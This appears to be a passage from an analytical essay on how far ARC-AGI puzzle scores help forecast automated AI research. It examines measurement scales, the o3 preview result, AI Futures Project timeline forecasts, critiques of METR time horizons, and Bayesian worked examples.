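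Cheaper and older models could fill some of the gaps. Many of them score in the middle of ARC-AGI-2's range, and a researcher could run them all on the same R&D tasks in the same month. Even a crude comparison of 20 models from different companies, all released within half a year, would be better evidence than any correlation now available. The researcher could also check whether adding ARC scores to ordinary benchmark scores better predicts performance on the R&D tasks.

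### Scales without equal units

Such a study could show which of two models is better at research, but showing by how much is much harder. Lewis argued in August 2026 that no existing measure of AI capability has equal units like the Celsius scale, where each degree is the same amount of warming. If that is right, no chart can show whether capability is growing steadily or speeding up.

The argument requires that a score reflect what the test measures, and that what the test measures reflect what we care about. A positive correlation at each link is enough to conclude that a higher scorer is probably better, but both links have to be almost exact to conclude that one gap is twice as large as another. Someone who gets six questions out of ten right is probably better at mathematics than someone who gets four, but we wouldn't call them 50% better.

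The Epoch Capabilities Index gets its units from the S-shaped curve in its formula. On a benchmark with a slope of 1, going from 27% to 50% takes one unit, and going from 50% to 88% takes two. Lewis points out that other curves would give different distances, and that a straight line with its ends cut off fitted the data just as well in one comparison by Ho and colleagues. If each benchmark can have its own curve shape, the data determine only the order of the models.

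Time horizons are measured in fixed units of time, but an extra hour need not represent the same gain in capability at every point on the scale. Opus 4.5 had a horizon of 293 minutes, and Opus 4.6's was 426 minutes longer. Measured in minutes, that single update was a larger advance than all earlier progress in AI. Lewis suggests that each step in difficulty multiplies the time people need by a constant factor. If so, an exponential rise in horizons could reflect steady progress.

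Epoch AI, by contrast, describes its index as linear, so a rise from 100 to 110 should be as impressive as one from 140 to 150. It also notes that, when the index came out, five points corresponded to roughly a doubling of the time horizon. Going from one hour to two would then raise the index as much as going from two to four, though the second step is twice as large in hours. The two scales can't both measure the same capability in equal units, and we can't tell from the scores which one does, if either.

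Agreement between two scales doesn't settle the matter either. In April, Epoch AI found that both its index and time horizons had sped up with the arrival of reasoning models. Lewis thinks the tests may be partly responsible. Many new reasoning benchmarks appeared at about the same time, and benchmarks released since 2024 have slopes about 1.5 times as steep as older ones. METR's collection also combines a set of very short tasks with a set of longer ones, and progress seems to speed up near the point where the two sets meet. Lewis admits that this is far from conclusive, since the models may have improved faster. But because the tests may have contributed to the speedup, the two measures confirm each other less strongly than they appear to.

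Stretching part of a scale does not change rankings, so the argument does not affect them or correlations calculated from them. Even ordinary correlations usually change little. Lewis found that the index correlates about 0.97 with the models' rank order on it. The argument also does not affect a measure such as hours saved on a specified task, provided that people use it only to talk about hours saved. It does mean that we cannot infer from a doubled puzzle score that research ability has doubled.

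However, ranking the models doesn't remove the effect of release dates. Ranking the six invented models from 1 to 6, with C and D tied on research, still gives a correlation of 0.93. Rankings also treat a lead of a tenth of a point the same as a lead of 40 points, so rankings near the top of a benchmark mostly reflect luck.

### The general factor in models and in people

In people, the general factor accounts for around half of the differences in test scores. The share is higher in most analyses of models, but this does not make models more general than people, because the models being compared vary widely in date, size and training budget. Similarly, if psychologists tested children aged five to 15 together, nearly every score would rise with age and the general factor would mostly reflect age. In *CogBattery*, where models took human-style tests, the share was no higher than is typical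 in people.

Models are built in different sizes, with matching amounts of training data, and size is the most obvious cause of the correlations between their test scores. People don't differ in a comparable way. Kearns (2026), in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, argues that the main dimensions found by Ilić and Gignac and by Ruan's team are largely proxies for the number of parameters. Zhu reports that after Kearns allowed for size, the average correlation between the tests in that data fell from 0.64 to 0.48. In *CogBattery*, the first dimension correlates 0.80 with the logarithm of the number of parameters.

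*CogBattery* reports a correlation involving working memory that is 0.32 in people but only 0.08 in models, although its wider comparison of how the tests group together is inconclusive. Krakauer writes that Ilić and Gignac preferred to call the models' general factor "achievement", which is similar to crystallized intelligence, and found little evidence of fluid intelligence in the models. Abstract puzzles are supposed to measure fluid intelligence, so a general factor of this kind is a poor reason to expect puzzle scores to predict research ability.

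Psychologists have long disagreed about why people's test scores correlate, too. A general factor might reflect one underlying ability, but it can also arise if each test draws on many small abilities and the tests overlap in which ones they use. Both would produce much the same correlations. Epoch AI describes a similar uncertainty about models. In its "deep" case, a single ability improves performance on unrelated tasks. In its "contingent" case, the tasks require separate work, and scores rise together because customers want models that can do everything and companies pay for the work on each task.

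The evidence slightly favors the contingent case. Epoch AI found a second, barely significant dimension. Models that score high on it do well at agentic tasks but worse at vision and some mathematics. The five highest-scoring models were all Claude models, which fits Anthropic's focus on agentic coding. Epoch AI finds stronger evidence in companies' heavy spending on training data for particular industries, which they would hardly need if improving one skill improved all the others. But some skills may still carry over, and companies may build a general ability by training on varied tasks.

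In the deep case, a model that gets better at puzzles should also get better at research. In the contingent case, puzzle scores predict research ability only while companies keep working on both, and the prediction fails for a model whose developer puts much more effort into one. Psychologists have had to infer which explanation is right for people from correlations and imperfect training studies. An AI company could test this in models by copying one, giving one copy extra training on abstract puzzles and the other the same amount of unrelated training, and comparing the two on R&D tasks neither has seen.

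## What puzzle scores add to forecasts of automated AI research

Until someone runs that experiment, forecasters have to judge how much a puzzle score helps predict when AI systems will do AI research without people. They faced this question in December 2024, when a model from OpenAI scored far higher on ARC-AGI-1 than any earlier language model. Enough time has passed to see who interpreted that score correctly.

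### The o3 preview

On December 20, 2024, the ARC Prize Foundation announced that a preview of OpenAI's o3 had solved 75.7% of a set of 100 private ARC-AGI-1 tasks, and 87.5% with about 172 times as much computing. In the announcement, *OpenAI o3 Breakthrough High Score on ARC-AGI-Pub* (2024), Chollet pointed out that OpenAI's earlier models had taken four years to get from 0% to 5%.

The model wrote out long chains of reasoning before it answered. It produced six of these per task in the cheaper run and 1,024 in the expensive one, which scored twelve points higher. The foundation later estimated that the two runs cost about $26 and $4,560 per task. People had solved such tasks for about $5 each.

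Chollet called the result a genuine breakthrough and wrote that "all intuition about AI capabilities will need to get updated for o3". He thought earlier models could only retrieve procedures they had learned in training, while o3 could combine them into a new procedure for an unfamiliar task, though he admitted he was guessing how. He also wrote that o3 was not artificial general intelligence (AGI), because it still failed some very easy tasks. He expected it might score under 30% on the upcoming ARC-AGI-2, even with a lot of computing power, while a smart person would score over 95%.

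The announcement also contained reasons to read the score more narrowly. OpenAI had trained the model on 75% of the benchmark's public training tasks, and the foundation had not tested a version without that training. A large ensemble of low-compute entries to the foundation's own contest could already score 81% on private tasks, so a score near that level does not require anything close to a researcher's ability. In *OpenAI's o3 model aced a test of AI reasoning*, the computer scientist Thomas Dietterich called the result "a very impressive leap in performance" but cautioned that outsiders knew too little about how o1 and o3 worked.

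### What the released o3 could do

OpenAI released o3 on April 16, 2025, and confirmed that it was not the version the foundation had tested. The released model scored 41% on ARC-AGI-1 at its low reasoning setting and 53% at medium. It scored about 3% on ARC-AGI-2, consistent with Chollet's guess of under 30%, though he had made that guess about a stronger model. At the high setting, o3 failed to answer most of the tasks, so the foundation left those runs off its leaderboard.

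By then METR had a separate measure of the skills used in AI R&D, the time horizon, which *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025) had introduced a month earlier. tdo (2025) lists the results for that year's models in *tdko's Shortform*. The released o3 had a 50% chance of completing software tasks that take people 92 minutes, and an 80% chance with tasks that take 20 minutes. GPT-5 reached 137 and 25 minutes at the same success rates that summer. Only seven of METR's 170 tasks were substantial AI R&D problems, so time horizons measured programming more than research. Still, a model that fails half of all 92-minute tasks is far from being able to run a research project.

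Time horizons did start doubling faster. In *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt (ryan_greenblatt, 2025) estimated that they had doubled about every 210 days historically, every 185 days in 2024 and every 135 days in 2025. He concluded that progress was somewhat faster than before but had involved no very large jumps. At the 2024 rate, time horizons would slightly more than double in the seven months between GPT-4o and the o3 preview. In those months, the best ARC-AGI-1 score from OpenAI's models rose from 5% to 87.5%.

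The o3 result was useful for detecting a new kind of model, but nearly useless for estimating how much research such a model could do. Models that reason at length before answering went on to do much better at programming and mathematics as well, so those who saw a turning point were right that something new had arrived. But the score fell from 75.7% to 3% as soon as the puzzles got harder, so it gave no good grounds for inferring that automated research was near. Those who saw a narrow feat were right about the score, but wrong if they concluded that nothing important had changed.

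### The forecast of November 2026

The AI Futures Project wrote *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI takes over AI research within a few years. Its *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026), published on November 10, forecasts that a "Superhuman AI Researcher" will likely arrive in 2027 unless there is a substantial deliberate slowdown. This is roughly the point at which a company would rather have only AI researchers than the world's best human researchers without any AI. Less than three months earlier, Daniel Kokotajlo, who expected it soonest, had put the chance of its arriving before 2029 at only 50%.

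Lifland and colleagues were swayed most by METR's estimate that Anthropic is improving its models about twice as fast as before, with perhaps 80% of the acceleration due to AI. They take this to mean that AI alone has made progress 1.7 times as fast. Simple arithmetic gives about the same figure, since the pace without AI would be 1.2 times the earlier pace, and 2 ÷ 1.2 is about 1.7. Even with Kokotajlo's settings, their model had given less than a 4% chance of so large an effect by November.

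However, METR would not be surprised by an overall pace of 1.3. The same arithmetic then gives 1.3 ÷ 1.06, or about 1.2, which is much less alarming. With a pace of 3, it gives 2.1.

The group used several methods to turn the speed-up into a date:

| Method | Forecast for the Superhuman AI Researcher |
|---|---|
| Extend the recent trend in research taste, the skill of choosing good experiments | July or September 2027 |
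| Extend the speed-up that staff report | Mid-2028 |
| Extend the share of Anthropic's R&D tasks at each level of automation | Late 2027 |
| Extend the speed-up gained per point of the Epoch Capabilities Index | July or December 2027 |
| Use a simple model by the researcher Tom Davidson | Some time in 2027 |
| Keep only those runs of the group's full model that match the 1.7 | February 2027 |

The six methods share much of their evidence, so their near agreement is less convincing than it looks. Most depend on data from one company, and if METR's estimate is too high, several of the dates move later. The last date also moves later when the group requires its model to match a speed-up of 1.2 in May as well, because that implies slower growth.

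None of these methods uses ARC scores directly. The puzzles could affect the forecasts only through the Epoch Capabilities Index, which includes ARC-AGI-1 and ARC-AGI-2, or through Anthropic's internal version of the index, which may or may not include them. The puzzles must have little influence on recent changes in the index, because scores near 100% hardly separate models, as Epoch AI's *Epoch Capabilities Index* points out. With the slope and difficulty that Epoch AI uses to illustrate ARC-AGI, a model at 161 on the index, roughly the top level in August, should score 96%, and one at 166 should score 99%.

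### Measures that forecasters can extend

Forecasting by extending a trend requires a measure that keeps rising and some idea of the level at which the event happens. ARC scores provide neither, because they stop at 100% and nobody knows what score an automated researcher would get. They also stay near zero for years and then rise sharply. A straight line through the scores of 0% in 2020 and 5% in 2024 would have reached 85% in 2088.

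Other measures also have problems. AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) considered extrapolating AI companies' revenue, which would reach $100 trillion a year around the end of 2031 if it kept growing at its recent rate. But revenue trends change all the time, and it is unclear how much revenue would indicate AGI, so the group preferred to extrapolate a measure of what AI systems can do.

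Time horizons seemed best suited to these forecasts because they have no upper limit and their unit is easy to understand. In AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), Kokotajlo moved his median date for an "Automated Coder" from late 2029 to mid-2028. A company with an Automated Coder would rather lay off its software engineers than stop using AI for programming.

By August the group trusted time horizons less. In *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) wrote that the method had "huge weaknesses". Nobody knows what time horizon an Automated Coder would have, or whether any finite one would be enough. People also disagree strongly about whether each doubling will come faster than the last, and the answer can change the forecast date a great deal. The group now gives most weight to coding uplift, which is how many times faster engineers work with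 AI than without it.

Its simplest model assumes that the gain, meaning uplift minus one, doubles at a constant rate:

months to go = doubling time × log₂((uplift needed − 1) ÷ (uplift now − 1))

Kokotajlo's median estimates in August were a current uplift of 2, an uplift of 20 for an Automated Coder, and a doubling time of five months for the gain, which is the uplift minus 1. The gain has to grow from 1 to 19, which takes about 4.2 doublings, or 21 months, so the Automated Coder would arrive around May 2028.

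The date depends heavily on today's uplift, which is hard to measure. If it was already 4, the average answer in a spring survey of Anthropic's staff, the same formula gives September 2027. If it was 1.04, which Kokotajlo regards as something like a lower bound, the formula gives spring 2030. The full model is more elaborate, but it also requires an estimate of today's uplift.

### Objections to time horizons

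Nathan Witkin, probably the harshest critic of time horizons, objects above all to METR's measurements of how long tasks take humans. In *Against the METR graph*, he estimates that METR had about three successful attempts per task, from people recruited mainly through its employees' professional contacts. METR paid them by the hour, which rewards slowness, though it also offered bonuses for speed. METR's engineers were 5 to 18 times as fast as these outsiders on issues from its own code. If an outsider needs five hours for a job and an engineer who knows the code needs one, a model with a "five-hour" horizon saves that engineer only an hour.

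Witkin also argues that the tasks are too tidy. METR rated them for messiness, and no model in the original study succeeded on more than 30% of the messier half. About a third of the task families he could check had public solutions, which models may have seen in training.

At least one of the errors understates the models' time horizons. METR counts only people's successful attempts, and ErnestScribbler found that including failures raises the horizons by 28% to 47%. A constant error wouldn't change the trend, but Witkin argues that the error probably isn't constant, because specialists may save far more time on long tasks than on short ones. This is possible, but nobody has shown how large the effect is. Nguyen and Fithian, who recalculated the time horizons, note that METR had no valid human measurement for 29% of the tasks and relied on an expert's estimate instead.

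*The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares extrapolated time horizons with data that OpenAI and Google published on their use of AI in real work. By extrapolation, the best models of September should have had an 80% chance of completing tasks that take people 26.7 hours. According to Naam, that is 133 times the task length in OpenAI's data and 177 times the length in Google's, which implies about 12 and 9 minutes. When Naam matched the extrapolation to the models the companies had used, the ratios fell to 33 and 41.

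Part of the gap may come from tasks that nobody could do. If a quarter of the jobs that staff assign are impossible as stated, even a perfect worker would never reach an 80% success rate. Naam discusses this objection and the possibilities that the index is a poor basis for extrapolation and that Anthropic is far ahead of the other companies. Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* puts the gap between METR's tasks and randomly chosen internal ones at only a factor of two or three. It also estimates that the 50% horizon is around 20 times as long on easy-to-check software tasks as on METR's tasks.

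If these estimates are roughly right, a model has many time horizons, and forecasts of automated research need the one for research that is hard to check, which nobody has measured well. Forecasts based on time horizons have also been too cautious. In January 2026, Cotra expected the longest horizon at the end of the year to be about 24 hours and gave a 20% chance that it would exceed about 40 hours. The best models now reportedly manage tasks of about a working week.

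### Objections to measured speed-up

Measured speed-up is closer than puzzle scores to what forecasters care about, but much of the evidence consists of employees' estimates. The AI Futures Project compares two results from surveys of Anthropic's staff, an uplift of 1.25 for a model from September 2025 and 4 for a model from April 2026. The first is a median among 30 heavy users and the second is a geometric mean, so part of the increase may come from the change of method. The group accepts that staff probably overestimate the speed-up, but argues that this matters little unless the bias has been growing. METR has found it hard to get well-calibrated answers to such questions.

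The estimates are also unstable. In August the group judged that events were moving at 70–90% of the speed of *AI 2027*. In November it judged that the acceleration due to AI was five months ahead of that scenario. The two judgments measure different things, but most of the change came from one heavily redacted report on one company. The public evidence is ambiguous too. METR's estimate is lower when it includes models from all developers, and according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR gives two possible explanations for the difference. Anthropic's earlier results may have understated its models' abilities, or its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than its rivals' models.

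A direct test of research taste might help more than another survey. In August, Brendan Halstead mentioned preliminary results from P-Zero Research in which Claude Opus 5 matched human experts in research taste, though only on tasks with checkable answers. Halstead came to think automated coding was nearer because of those results. None of the three forecasters, Halstead, Lifland and Kokotajlo, cited a puzzle score as a reason for their forecasts that month.

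### A worked example

Puzzle scores could still deserve some weight, and Bayes' rule can be used to calculate how much. In an example with made-up figures, a forecaster gives a 20% chance that AI will do AI research without people within two years. A model then gets a high score on a puzzle benchmark. The forecaster thinks the chance of such a score is 90% if AI will do research without people by then, and 60% if it won't.

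Imagine 100 worlds that fit this description. Automated research is coming in 20 of them, and 18 of those have a high score. It isn't coming in the other 80, and 48 of those have a high score too. The new chance is therefore

18 ÷ (18 + 48) = 0.27

The high score has raised the forecast from 20% to 27%. Now suppose that companies train their models on puzzles of this kind, so that a high score has a probability of 0.85 even where automated research is not coming. Then 68 of the 80 worlds have a high score, and the chance is

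18 ÷ (18 + 68) = 0.21

The score is as high as before, but the forecaster learns almost nothing from it. How far a score should move a forecast depends on how many times more likely the score is in one kind of world than in the other. That ratio is 1.5 in the first case and about 1.06 in the second. An observation with a ratio of 4 would raise the same 20% forecast to 50%, which is why a trustworthy measurement of speed-up could move a forecast much further than a puzzle score could.

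Forecasters can easily count the same evidence several times. High scores on the three ARC benchmarks aren't independent, because they come from the same companies' models, trained with similar methods. A model that does well on one version will probably do well on the next, whether or not automated research is coming. If each high score had a likelihood ratio of 1.5, treating the three as independent would raise the chance of automated research from 20% to 46%, which overstates the evidence. A forecaster who already knows the model's time horizon can make the same mistake. For that forecaster, the puzzle score is new evidence only to the extent that it is surprising for a model with that horizon, and often it isn't surprising at all.

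### Low scores as evidence of distance

With the first set of figures, a low score would have been stronger evidence than a high one. Only 2 of the 20 worlds with automated research have a low score, compared with 32 of the other 80, so a low score would lower the chance of automated research from 20% to about 6%. This seems to support people who take low scores as proof that automated research is far off.

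Some people reasoned this way about o3. One commentator wrote in April 2025 that a score of 3% on ARC-AGI-2 was clear evidence that the best models were far from human-level general intelligence. The commentator took failure on the puzzles as proof that a model lacked general intelligence, though solving them would not prove that it had it. The commentator expected models to improve only somewhat in two years and saw no reason to think they could reach AGI within five. Fifteen months later, GPT-5.6 scored 92.5% on the same benchmark.

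The argument is reasonable as a claim about general intelligence, if that means being able to do whatever ordinary people find easy. But a system can do research without being good at everything people find easy, so the argument fails as a claim about research. For example, GPT-5.6 Sol proved the cycle double cover conjecture when it could barely play the ARC-AGI-3 games.

Those probabilities are also wrong for a new benchmark. The foundation looks for puzzles that people find easy and current models fail, and Chollet has written that AGI will have arrived when nobody can make such puzzles any more. A low score at launch therefore mostly reflects how the puzzles were chosen. Suppose the probability of a low score is 0.9 if automated research is coming within two years and 0.98 if it isn't (these figures are also invented). A low score then lowers the chance of automated research within two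 years only from 20% to 19%.

A score near zero is also a poor guide to how long it will stay there. On Epoch AI's curve for ARC-AGI, a rise from 20% to 80% corresponds to about 13 index points. In August the AI Futures Project estimated progress at 15 points a year, so that rise would take less than a year. A forecaster who waits for the score to start rising may get very little warning, and the rise may mean that AI systems are nearing the benchmark's maximum score rather than becoming able to do research.

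A low score is more informative when the benchmark has been around for a while, developers have worked on it, and the harness lets the model keep its reasoning. If a company spent a year trying to raise a model's score and failed, that would be good evidence that the model lacks an ability, though research may not require that ability.

### What to ask of a new score

Before looking at a new score, a forecaster should write down how likely a high one would be if automated research were still ten years away. Once the score is known, it is too easy to decide that it was significant or that everyone had expected it. For o3, the 81% scored by an ensemble of contest programs and the model's training on public tasks should both have raised that probability. The obvious follow-up was to ask OpenAI for the score of a model without that training.

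The version tested also matters, since the released o3 scored much lower than the preview. Researchers who want to know how well a model will work for them need a score for the version they can run, measured in their own harness and at a price they would pay.

The last thing to check is whether the model improved at anything its developer had not been working on. Suppose a company had ignored abstract puzzles, but its new model did far better on them than the last one and also designed evaluations that METR's staff wanted to use. A puzzle score like that might have a probability of 0.3 if automated research is near and 0.1 if it isn't. It would then raise the 20% to 43%, even though it might well be lower than the scores of models trained for the test.
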